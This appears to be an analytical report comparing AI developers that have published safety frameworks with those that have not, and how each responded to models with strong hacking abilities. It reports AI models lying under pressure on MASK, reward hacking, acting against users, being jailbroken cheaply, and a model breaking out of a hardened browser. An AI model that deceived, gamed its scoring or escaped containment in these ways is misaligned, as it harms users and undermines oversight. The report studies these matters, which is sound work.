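Singer adds that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Z.ai signed there. Singer does not think this necessarily reflected a lack of interest. Chinese policy often starts with a domestic version of an international idea, and red lines may have seemed too restrictive while the government was trying to encourage AI. If so, company attitudes explain only part of why some developers have frameworks and others don't.

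The evidence on whether Chinese companies keep these promises is mixed. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. They also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments, announced that July. A reader disputes this in a comment under the article, saying the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first. Researchers should check those disclosures before treating DeepSeek's absence as a sign of weaker commitment.

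Chinese organisations could also draw on a detailed domestic example. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out a process for monitoring and managing frontier risks. They also published tests of Chinese and foreign models based on it. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step forward, because Chinese evaluations had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory used testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute.

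METR and Zhu do not count the Shanghai framework, and it does not bind Alibaba or Z.ai. But it shows that Chinese regulation did not prevent an organisation from publishing a framework. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 is further evidence. Regulation may have given other companies less reason to publish, but they could have done so.

Some Chinese companies have done safety work without a published framework. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. In October 2026, Concordia AI reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and covered DeepSeek's methods for limiting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. DeepSeek was doing this work before it published its framework, so a later study should not credit the framework with starting it.

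Recording only whether a company has a framework leaves out this activity and makes non-adopters look less active on safety than they are. But a new department matters only if it can influence releases, and research on reward hacking may also serve commercial aims, since customers want agents that actually finish their tasks. These examples show some safety work among non-adopters, though much less than the leading adopters document in their system cards.

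### What Mistral adds

Mistral, like Z.ai and DeepSeek, releases open weights and trails the leading American models, but China does not regulate it as a domestic company. Mistral also promised a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments, so the lack of a promise can't explain why it hasn't published one. If the adopters' lead came mainly from being outside China, it should shrink when Mistral is the only comparison. The scores from the summer 2026 AI Safety Index allow a rough test of this.

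| Non-adopters compared with the five adopters | Gap in overall score | Gap in Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Mistral | 1.45 | 1.48 |

The overall gap between adopters and non-adopters grows when the Chinese companies are left out, so being Chinese can't fully explain the non-adopters' low scores. In Current Harms, nearly the entire gap comes from Mistral. The three Chinese companies together score almost as well there as the adopters. This could be because Chinese regulation partly replaces a framework, or because the companies trained their models well.

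Mistral's poor result is not clear evidence that frameworks work either, because Mistral differs from the adopters in attitude and business, and these differences could have caused both its low score and its lack of a framework. Its leaders play down frontier risks, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". The Future of Life Institute notes that defence brings in 10–15% of the company's revenue. Mistral also markets its open models to customers who fear losing access to closed ones, and a promise to monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model would conflict with that offer.

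### What Mistral has published under the EU Code

Mistral may have a framework that outsiders can't see. It has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed as well, while Alibaba and DeepSeek have not. The Code's safety chapter requires a framework that describes who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

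According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, companies must also give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it is released. They need to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if this is needed to reduce risks, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes an exemption for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". *AI Act Documents* explains that the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models on the European market. Large 4 is Mistral's largest and most capable model, so it is more likely to fall under the chapter than the company's earlier models.

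Mistral has no known public framework, or summary of one, under the Code. Its models may fall outside the safety chapter, it may have sent the AI Office a framework without publishing it, or it may not have met its obligations. If Mistral already had an unpublished framework in early 2026, its last place in the index would be evidence that a framework can fail to produce good safety practice. A researcher who coded Mistral as untreated would instead count that ranking as evidence that frameworks improve safety practice.

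Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 on its own servers on 6 October 2026 but held back the weights until 29 October. It said that in the meantime cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would attack a version with reduced moderation. When it released the weights, it also published the model's refusal rates for malicious hacking requests. The release involved more outside testing than is recorded in the index for any of Mistral's earlier models, and it resembled what adopters do.

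The outside testers may not have tested the model that the public can now download. Mistral continued training the model during those three weeks, and its score on Terminal-Bench rose from 28% to 41%, but the testers may have seen only the preview. Many frameworks require new tests after a large gain in capability for this reason. The refusal rates concern hacking, so they don't show whether Mistral has improved on biology, where its previous flagship answered every hazardous virology question.

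### How much one company can settle

Mistral disproves the claim that only Chinese companies do badly without a published framework. But we can't use it to estimate how much of the adopters' lead comes from frameworks, because we would need to know how a typical non-Chinese company behaves without one, and Mistral may not be typical. Thinking Machines, another non-Chinese company without a full framework, prepared its first model much as an adopter would. Replacing Mistral with Thinking Machines would turn one of the largest gaps in the comparison into one of the smallest.

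Mistral also does not show what a framework would do for a Chinese company. Chinese rules might make a framework redundant, or a framework might fill the gap those rules leave on biological weapons and loss of control. Until December 2026, no Chinese company in the index had a framework, so the data could not show which was true. DeepSeek is the first company that could help settle this, and its earlier models' weak refusals on hacking and virology provide a baseline.

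## What changed at xAI and Meta after they adopted late?

After xAI and Meta adopted safety frameworks in 2025, both reported more safety testing, but other changes at the two companies could explain it. xAI began publishing model cards in the same month as its final framework, and removed the framework's only numerical limits less than a year later. Meta's testing grew around the time it released a new version of its framework, when it also had new AI leadership, a closed flagship model and legal trouble. Comparing a developer with its own past is a fairer test than comparing xAI with Alibaba, because it removes differences that stay fixed, such as home country or founder. But it can't separate a framework's effect from the effects of other changes in the same months.

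### A draft, a missed deadline and Grok 4

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)*, published on 10 February 2025, covered only future models "not currently in development". It named six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills in biology and hacking, but the limits were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI admitted that its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed", and it promised an updated version within three months.

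xAI had not published a final safety framework by the end of May, and in July it released Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reports that earlier Grok models had also come out without published safety tests. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless".

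xAI may not have broken its own draft framework. Grok 4 may already have been in development in February, which would have exempted it, and the draft said only that xAI "may publish" test results. The company had made a firmer promise in Seoul to disclose what its models can do and how it assesses their risks.

The result for xAI depends on which adoption date a study uses. If the study dates adoption from the draft, which METR (2025) listed among published policies, Grok 4 counts as a release under the framework, and the framework looks like a failure. If the study dates adoption from the final text in August, Grok 4 is the last release before adoption, and the model cards that followed make the framework look like a success.

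### Two limits that asked for little

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the final version, appeared on 20 August 2025. It applied to current models and set two numerical conditions for deployment. A model had to lie in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

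MASK uses a neutral question to establish what a model believes, then tests it on the same matter in a scenario that encourages lying. In one scenario, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer to the neutral question.

Critics called both limits nearly meaningless. MASK detects models that lie because their instructions pressure them to. The larger worry about loss of control is a model that hides its own aims, and such a model could behave well during the test. A limit of 50% is also very loose, especially because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, for example, lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

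Another weakness was that xAI didn't specify whether the limit on restricted questions applied to users who try jailbreaks. If one jailbreak works reliably, an attacker can use it every time, so a low average on a fixed set of questions offers little protection.

xAI's flagship also met the honesty limit from the start. Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on MASK, and the limit was the same 50% that the draft had given as an example. A limit that today's model passes can still restrain tomorrow's. But a week later xAI released the coding model that scored 71.9%. The framework had no exemption for coding models, though it did allow that a release's expected benefits might outweigh the risk shown by a benchmark.

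The final text also dropped the draft's limits on dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives scores on five of the six tests.

| Test | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (solving problems in virology experiments) | 15% | 55% | 54% |
| WMDP-Bio (hazardous biology knowledge) | 65% | 87% | 91% |
| ProtocolQA (correcting laboratory protocols) | 50% | 76% | 79% |
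| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% | 53% |
| WMDP-Cyber (hazardous hacking knowledge) | 50% | 79% | 91% |

Grok 4 exceeded all five example limits in xAI's draft. This doesn't prove that it would have failed, because xAI measured the scores without safeguards and the draft didn't specify whether its limits applied with safeguards on or off. In the final version, xAI relied instead on filters that block a narrow list of biology and chemistry topics, drawn up with SecureBio, the research organisation RAND and others. This is defensible, since a model that knows biology is useful to researchers, but xAI dropped the capability limits soon after releasing a model that exceeded its own examples.

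Some promises became weaker too. In the draft, xAI wrote that if it learned of an imminent catastrophe it "would immediately notify" law enforcement. In the final version, it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted.

### No number survives

xAI has revised the framework twice since then. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both limits word for word. It also took its definition of catastrophic risk from California's new law, which lowered the number of casualties it focused on from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

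xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026 and contains neither limit. It refers to thresholds, risk tiers and acceptance criteria but doesn't state any of them.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August and December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on MASK | Placeholder, such as under 50% | Under 50% | No limit, and MASK not named |
| Answers to restricted questions | No limit | Under 5% | No limit |
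| Dangerous capabilities | Placeholders for six tests | No limits | Tiers mentioned but not stated |
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Malicious use, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, manipulation |

In other ways, the 2026 text is stricter. xAI now promises to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to carry out a full assessment at least once a year. It has also removed the clause about benefits outweighing a benchmark result. These changes partly address the Future of Life Institute's criticism that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a release decision. The institute's grades predate this text.

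The new promise is much harder to check because the company decides what is acceptable by criteria it hasn't published. In August 2025, anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and ask xAI to explain itself. xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, reports in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) that the model is below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67% on VCT, where expert virologists average 22% and the draft had suggested a limit of 15%. Readers can't tell how far below the current threshold 67% is.

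xAI changed the honesty test in the same summer. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67%, under a new grading method that doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This is reasonable, because a model told to act as a zoo's marketing assistant may not be deceiving anyone. But the score can't be compared with Grok 4's 43%, or with the 27% that xAI reported for Grok 4.20 in April. xAI also now treats the score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company therefore made the test easier and removed the pass mark at about the same time.

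### What followed adoption at xAI

The clearest change is that xAI now publishes model cards. It had published none when it released Grok 4, and it has since published them for at least six models. The cards also come out sooner. Grok 4's card came more than a month after the model. Grok 4.5 launched in July 2026 without a model card or safety benchmarks, as Forkast reported, but its card followed within a week. Grok 4.6's card is dated 12 August, the same day xAI put the model on the European market, according to SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Five days later, xAI corrected several results and listed the corrections, but it has not listed changes to its framework in the same way.

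The framework seems to have shaped the early cards. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) groups its safety tests under the framework's three headings: abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. But the framework did not require a public card for each model, and stated only that xAI may share results with "relevant audiences". Journalists and rival researchers had criticised the missing card for Grok 4 a few weeks earlier, and that criticism could have led xAI to publish both the card and the framework.

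The cards include unflattering results, so they are more than advertising. For Grok 4.20, xAI ran an automated audit that placed three generations of the model in scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour. Grok 4 came out before the final framework, and Grok 4.1 came out three months after it.

| Behaviour in xAI's audit | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps with misuse in conversation | 19% | 33% | 14% |
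| Helps with misuse as an agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Helps with misuse when its system prompt encourages it | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Supports a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| Acts against the user | 23% | 22% | 14% |

Grok 4.1 did worse than Grok 4 on four of the five measures and about the same on the other, which is not what we would expect if adopting the framework had quickly improved the models. Grok 4.20 then improved on most of the measures, but became more willing to help with misuse when its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) encouraged it. xAI attributes this to the model's improved ability to follow such instructions, which it also suggests as a reason for the better MASK score. By xAI's own account, at least some of the changes in the scores therefore came from differences in training that had little to do with its policy. The audit is also xAI's own, and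 the company may have trained later models with these behaviours in mind.

xAI's framework is more likely to have made a difference in biology than in any other area. xAI wrote in the Grok 4.20 card that it had added filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge in response to test results, which is how a framework is supposed to work. Grok 4.3's relatively strong refusals in virology are consistent with the framework having had an effect. xAI's 2025 frameworks were also most specific about biology and chemistry, with a list of topics to block and a limit on answers.

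Independent tests of newer models are less favourable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's safeguards for under $300 and estimated that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost at least $14,000. Two weeks earlier, xAI had reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of forbidden requests under jailbreak attacks. Both results can be true, because xAI averaged over many attacks and FAR.AI looked for the cheapest one that works reliably, which matters more to an attacker. Outside testers also examined Grok 4.6's hacking abilities before August, with its safeguards off. xAI reports that they confirmed its own results, but doesn't name the testers.

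### What did not follow

In June 2026, almost a year after the final framework, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team, a defined decision-maker, or any advisory, audit or oversight body. The new framework's governance section is one paragraph and names no person or committee. xAI also declined to fill in the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition of the index, so it became less open with at least one outside assessor while its model cards improved.

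The reviewers complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on whether its models can automate AI research. The cards from July and August include such data, but xAI presents it as a selling point. An early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to speed up its own operation, worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes, three of which xAI adopted. xAI's 2026 framework, unlike Google DeepMind's, does not list automating AI research among its main risks.

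The scandal over Grok's image generator, around New Year 2026, is weaker evidence against xAI's framework than it first appears, because the framework's limits concerned lying and dangerous questions in biology and chemistry. xAI could have met both limits while users made millions of sexualised images. But xAI had also written that Grok's presence on X helped it spot risks in public and respond rapidly, and the images spread on X for days. The 2026 framework still doesn't include sexual images among its main risks, and the child safety test in Grok 4.6's model card covers a model that produces only text.

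xAI changed a great deal as a company between these releases. Grok 4.5 was its first model since going public and buying Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Shareholders and business customers both have reasons to want documentation. Most of the two latest cards is about coding, office work and engineering, and xAI writes that their main purpose is to describe what the models can do. New legal duties are another possible reason for both the cards and the 2026 framework.

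### Meta's rise

Meta published its first framework in February 2025, narrowed its scope a month later, and published version 2 in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 2 explains in more detail how Meta identifies risks and how they could unfold, and it adds provisions on loss of control. But the institute's reviewers also found that Meta had weakened its promise to pause, did not disclose its thresholds, and gave the board no power over deployment. They thought its coverage of chemical and biological risks was inadequate.

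Meta's practice improved. The reviewers noted that it had run more tests, both internally and with outsiders, though none for manipulation. Its bug bounty covers some catastrophic risks. Meta still lacked other things that a framework might be expected to bring, such as an audit of whether it follows its own policy. The reviewers also criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which can discourage staff from speaking up about safety.

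In the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place in December 2025 to fourth in summer 2026, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The change in rank exaggerates Meta's progress, since its grade rose one step, from D to D+. Z.ai fell from D to D− and xAI from D to F, so Meta would have overtaken both and placed fourth even if its grade had stayed the same.

Between the two editions of the index, the institute added indicators for serious incidents and military use to the Current Harms domain, and one new reviewer joined the panel. The serious incidents indicator was likely to lower xAI's score after the image scandal, so some of xAI's fall may come from a change in what the institute measured.

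A more basic problem is that both companies had frameworks before the December 2025 edition, so changes in their ranks since then can't show the difference between having a framework and not having one. A before-and-after comparison would need to start with evidence from 2024.

### What else changed at Meta

Meta reorganised its AI work in mid-2025 under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. New leaders can change how a company tests its models whether or not a policy requires it, and they can also rewrite the policy. If Wang's team wanted more testing, that could explain both version 2 of the policy and the extra tests.

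Meta also moved away from open weights. It had built its reputation on Llama, a family of models anyone could download, but launched its newer flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Muse Spark 1.1 among the major releases of July 2026, alongside GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5. Safeguards are easier to enforce on a closed model, so Meta's safeguards could improve even if its attitude to risk did not. Muse Spark is also a new kind of product for Meta, which now competes with companies that publish long system cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection comparing such documents, includes cards for two later versions of Muse Spark.

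Meta's framework may have contributed to its decision to close the weights. But Meta also had a good commercial reason to close them, because closed weights stop competitors from using an expensive model for free.

Legal pressure may also have contributed. Meta lost a court case in New Mexico over children's safety, a subject far from biological weapons, but such a loss gives a company more reason to document its precautions everywhere. Meta's grade for Current Harms was still only D−, lower than those of Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no framework.

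### Two companies moving in opposite directions

One success and one failure don't show that frameworks have zero effect. In an invented example, a framework adds 1 point to any company's safety practice, while other changes lower xAI's score by 2 points and raise Meta's by 1. xAI then falls by 1 point and Meta rises by 2. The results would be the same if frameworks did nothing and the other changes were worth −1 and +2. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of what each company would have done without a framework, and the two companies' circumstances were too different to base either estimate on the other company.

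The cases show that publishing a framework is not enough to make a developer safer. xAI still lacked a visible safety team after having a final framework for most of a year, and it went ahead with a release despite its first known breach of a numerical limit. The cases also give reason not to treat adoption as permanent, since xAI deleted its limits and Meta weakened its promise to pause.

A framework may also do more at a company that has the staff to carry it out. Meta had scored at least 60% on the White House commitments before it published a framework, so it already had practices that a policy could build on. xAI had few people who could make decisions based on thresholds. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's original framework 21% and xAI's 16%, a difference too small to explain much. But the staffing explanation is a hypothesis fitted after the fact to two companies, and Meta's size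 and new leadership would explain the outcomes about as well.

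## How did developers with and without frameworks respond to the same hacking risk?

In 2026, developers with and without safety frameworks both held back models that had become good at hacking. OpenAI cited its framework when it slowed down GPT-6 Astra. Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral took precautions without a published framework, while xAI had a framework but isn't known to have delayed a model. Developers can slow a release without a framework, but having one may affect how early they act and what has to happen before they go ahead.

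These cases are easier to compare than xAI and Meta in the years after they adopted frameworks, because the developers faced a similar problem within a few months of each other.

### How similar the models were

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, compares several of the models on three hacking benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether it can turn a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai lists Anthropic's scores under Fable 5, but eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the same scores for Mythos 5. Fable has guardrails to keep users from the hacking abilities available in Mythos.

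| Model | Published framework? | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |
| Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | Yes | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GLM-5.3 | No | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | No | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | No | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as the American models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. It had still improved quickly over GLM-5.2, solving more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2's hacking abilities as similar to those of a Claude model from February.

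Kimi K3 was even weaker. UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American government institutes, tested it together in July. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that K3 failed to run commands of its choosing on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks.

The risk was therefore similar but not equal. Astra, which broke out of a hardened web browser in OpenAI's tests, was more dangerous than any model Z.ai or Moonshot is known to have had. If OpenAI was more cautious than they were, that may be partly because its model posed a greater risk.

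### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

In its own account, OpenAI tied its restrictions on Astra to its framework's Critical threshold for hacking. But the framework does not explain everything OpenAI did that August, because the company linked a two-week pause in some of its training to the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI had also limited an earlier model, GPT-5.6, but for a different reason: the US government told it to restrict the model to selected partners at first, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol is a closer match for GLM-5.3 than Astra is, so in the better-matched pair, the developer with a framework was at least partly following government instructions.

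Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to organisations that it has vetted, and offers Fable, which has guardrails, more widely. DeepLearning.AI describes this as a permanent arrangement, unlike Z.ai's temporary one. The restriction on Mythos is stricter than anything Z.ai or Moonshot imposed. It is good evidence that Anthropic was cautious, but much weaker evidence that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the reason. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automating AI research, and neither implies a limit on hacking. Anthropic can also restrict a model when no rule requires it.

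xAI's framework also covered hacking. The company released Grok 4.6 in mid-August, within days of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the two models almost the same score on a general index of capability, 61 for Grok and 60 for GLM, although that index does not measure hacking. xAI had outsiders test Grok's hacking abilities, but there is no known delay or special access scheme. Perhaps Grok was below xAI's unpublished thresholds and needed neither, but outsiders can't check.

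### Z.ai holds back its weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. In the model card, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed "faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, but DeepLearning.AI suggests the company was surprised by how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

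According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying the release of weights. His remark doesn't rule out that a Chinese lab had delayed a model over safety and said nothing, or given another reason.

Z.ai delayed only the release of the weights. Subscribers to its coding plan could use GLM-5.3 from launch day, as 杨 (2026) reported in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* for the Chinese outlet DoNews. Z.ai added safeguards against malicious requests to its own service and kept the most sensitive attack features for vetted security partners. It said the work before the open release was meant to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while preserving its value for defence.

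Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said the company had added the two weeks of safety evaluation because of the model's advanced hacking abilities, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence allows commercial use, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before it offers the model to others as a service. That condition affects large cloud companies but will not stop a criminal who downloads the model.

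It is hard to say what the two weeks achieved. The model card reports many benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai found a problem or fixed one. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once its weights were public. Before the two weeks were up, the company released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash.

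The delay may also have helped by giving defenders a head start. At the launch, Z.ai disclosed that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan other projects for bugs. If maintainers fixed some of those flaws before attackers had the weights, the delay reduced the harm GLM-5.3 could do, even if the model itself was no safer.

### Moonshot trims a skill

Moonshot also waited to release the weights of Kimi K3, but not for safety reasons. In *Kimi K3* (2026), its launch post of 16 July, it promised the weights by 27 July and said it was working out technical details with the companies and volunteers who would help others run the model. The government institutes tested K3 during those eleven days. They may not have needed Moonshot's help, because K3 was already available through its paid service.

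Moonshot waited 11 days between launch and releasing open weights, and Z.ai waited 14, so the length of the wait alone barely distinguishes Moonshot's ordinary technical delay from Z.ai's safety delay. Z.ai's delay differs in its stated purpose and the work with security partners, but the evidence for both is mostly Z.ai's own statements.

By October, Moonshot had gone further by removing hacking-related data from the material used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, including the simulated environments in which the model practised, while keeping its general coding skills. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* reported that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called the company's account frank and unusual for a product launch.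 Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release the next day.

Removing the data suits open weights better than a delay or a trained refusal. Anyone who downloads the model would have to teach it the missing hacking skill, rather than just remove a refusal. Moonshot also gave up potential revenue by removing the data, because companies will pay for a model with that skill to test their own defences.

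The reduction was modest, though. K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than Kimi K3, so Moonshot slowed the growth of its models' hacking ability without reversing it. The company's promise not to advance the frontier of hacking ability also shares a weakness with the standard Thinking Machines applied to Inkling, because it permits more risk whenever another developer advances the frontier.

Z.ai gave its model practice at finding flaws during training and then delayed releasing the weights, while Moonshot removed such practice from its training. Neither company had published a safety framework, so frameworks can't explain the difference.

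### The responses side by side

The table adds Mistral, which held back the weights of Large 4 in October while outsiders attacked the model.

| Developer and model | Published framework? | Did it cover hacking? | Action | Duration | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Yes, with a Critical threshold | Restricted internal work, delayed release, strengthened safeguards | 27 days from warning to release | Critical threshold and the Hugging Face break-in |
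| Anthropic, Mythos | Yes | Unclear whether it required the limits | Vetted organisations only | Open-ended | Hacking ability |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | Yes | Yes, with no stated threshold | Outside tests | No known delay | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | No | – | Delayed weights, reserved some features for vetted partners | 14 days | Hacking ability |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | No | – | Delayed weights | 11 days planned | Technical preparation |
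| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | No | – | Removed hacking data from training | Lasting | Avoid advancing the frontier of hacking |
| Mistral, Large 4 | No | – | Delayed weights during outside attacks | 23 days | Security testing |

A framework is clearly part of the stated reason only in OpenAI's case. The other developers' actions cover most of what a framework would require: a delay, outside testing, special access for trusted users, and a limit on the model's abilities. A study that measured only whether a developer took some precaution against hacking would score all three companies without a framework as "yes", and might well score xAI lower.

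Two differences remain: OpenAI acted while Astra was in development, and its restrictions applied to its own staff. Z.ai and Mistral had already opened their models to users when they began the final round of tests. OpenAI's framework explicitly requires protection during development at the Critical level, so we would expect OpenAI to act this early if the framework mattered. Moonshot also acted early, but to shape its model rather than secure it.

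The developers also differed in what ended the delay. Z.ai announced at the start that its evaluation would take two weeks, and released the weights on schedule. A test with a fixed end date can still catch a serious problem, but the plan did not specify what result would keep the weights private. OpenAI's framework allows release only if the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. This condition is stricter on paper, although OpenAI itself decides when it has been met. Astra came out less than four weeks after the first warning, similar to Mistral's 23 days.

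Z.ai may also have an unpublished internal policy. If that policy prompted the delay, the table records evidence for frameworks as evidence against them.

### Governments were pressing all of them

The US government had already intervened over hacking. On 12 June, it barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026). Fortune reports that the order came after Amazon researchers got past Fable's guardrails and exposed its hacking abilities. Later that month, officials were still debating how Anthropic should release the two models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

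In August, Anthropic was still vetting users of Mythos even though the government had lifted the controls. A formal order can't explain the continued vetting, but fear of another one might. After its experience with GPT-5.6, OpenAI had the same reason to restrict Astra before anyone told it to. Government pressure explains both companies' behavior at least as well as a safety framework does. Both could easily have contributed, because a company that expects officials to ask what it did about a dangerous model benefits from having a written procedure to show them.

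The Chinese government was applying pressure too. On 9 July, the policy institute FDD (2026) noted that China's Commerce Ministry had reportedly met Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and others to discuss export controls on advanced models, including open ones. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced its delay. An analysis in Lawfare predicted that Chinese regulators would eventually rein in very capable open models because hackers would use them in ways that embarrassed the Communist Party. A company expecting such rules might want to show that it could restrain itself.

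There is a reasonable argument against this explanation. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials in Beijing did not consider them an unacceptable risk. If the government tolerated GLM-5.2 in June, Z.ai had no obvious obligation to delay GLM-5.3 in August. But GLM-5.3 was much better at building attacks, and the meetings took place between June and August.

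Moonshot announced its limits about a week after China published draft export controls on AI tools for hacking. Earlier conversations with officials could have led to the limits, but the draft can't have, because a company has to filter data before training on it.

American threats against Chinese developers are a weaker explanation. Lawfare reported that, after Kimi K3 came out, the US Treasury secretary said sanctions were an option. But the White House was complaining that Moonshot had copied American models by training on their outputs, and making K3.1 Pro worse at hacking would not have addressed that complaint.

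### Liability and publicity

Companies rarely say they are being cautious because they fear lawsuits, so the influence of that fear is hard to trace. It is most plausible as a motive for OpenAI, whose agents had just broken into another company's systems. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is also more directly involved in any harm than one whose model a stranger has downloaded and altered. This could make closed developers more careful whether or not they have a framework, and most closed developers in the comparison have one.

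Publicity is an easier motive to see, because a company that delays a model for being too good at hacking also advertises how good the model is. Z.ai announced its delay alongside its benchmark scores, a list of flaws the model had discovered and a slogan about giving the open world "an open shield". It also had critics to answer. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers had raised concerns about GLM-5.2 in June. If Z.ai also hoped to impress investors, it did not succeed that day, when its shares fell nearly 4%.

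The same suspicion applies to OpenAI, which described Astra's dangers in several public posts before selling access to it. Publicity probably shaped how all these companies presented their decisions, but it is a less convincing explanation for Moonshot's data filtering, because a lower score on a hacking test is an unusual thing to advertise.

### A delay costs an open developer little

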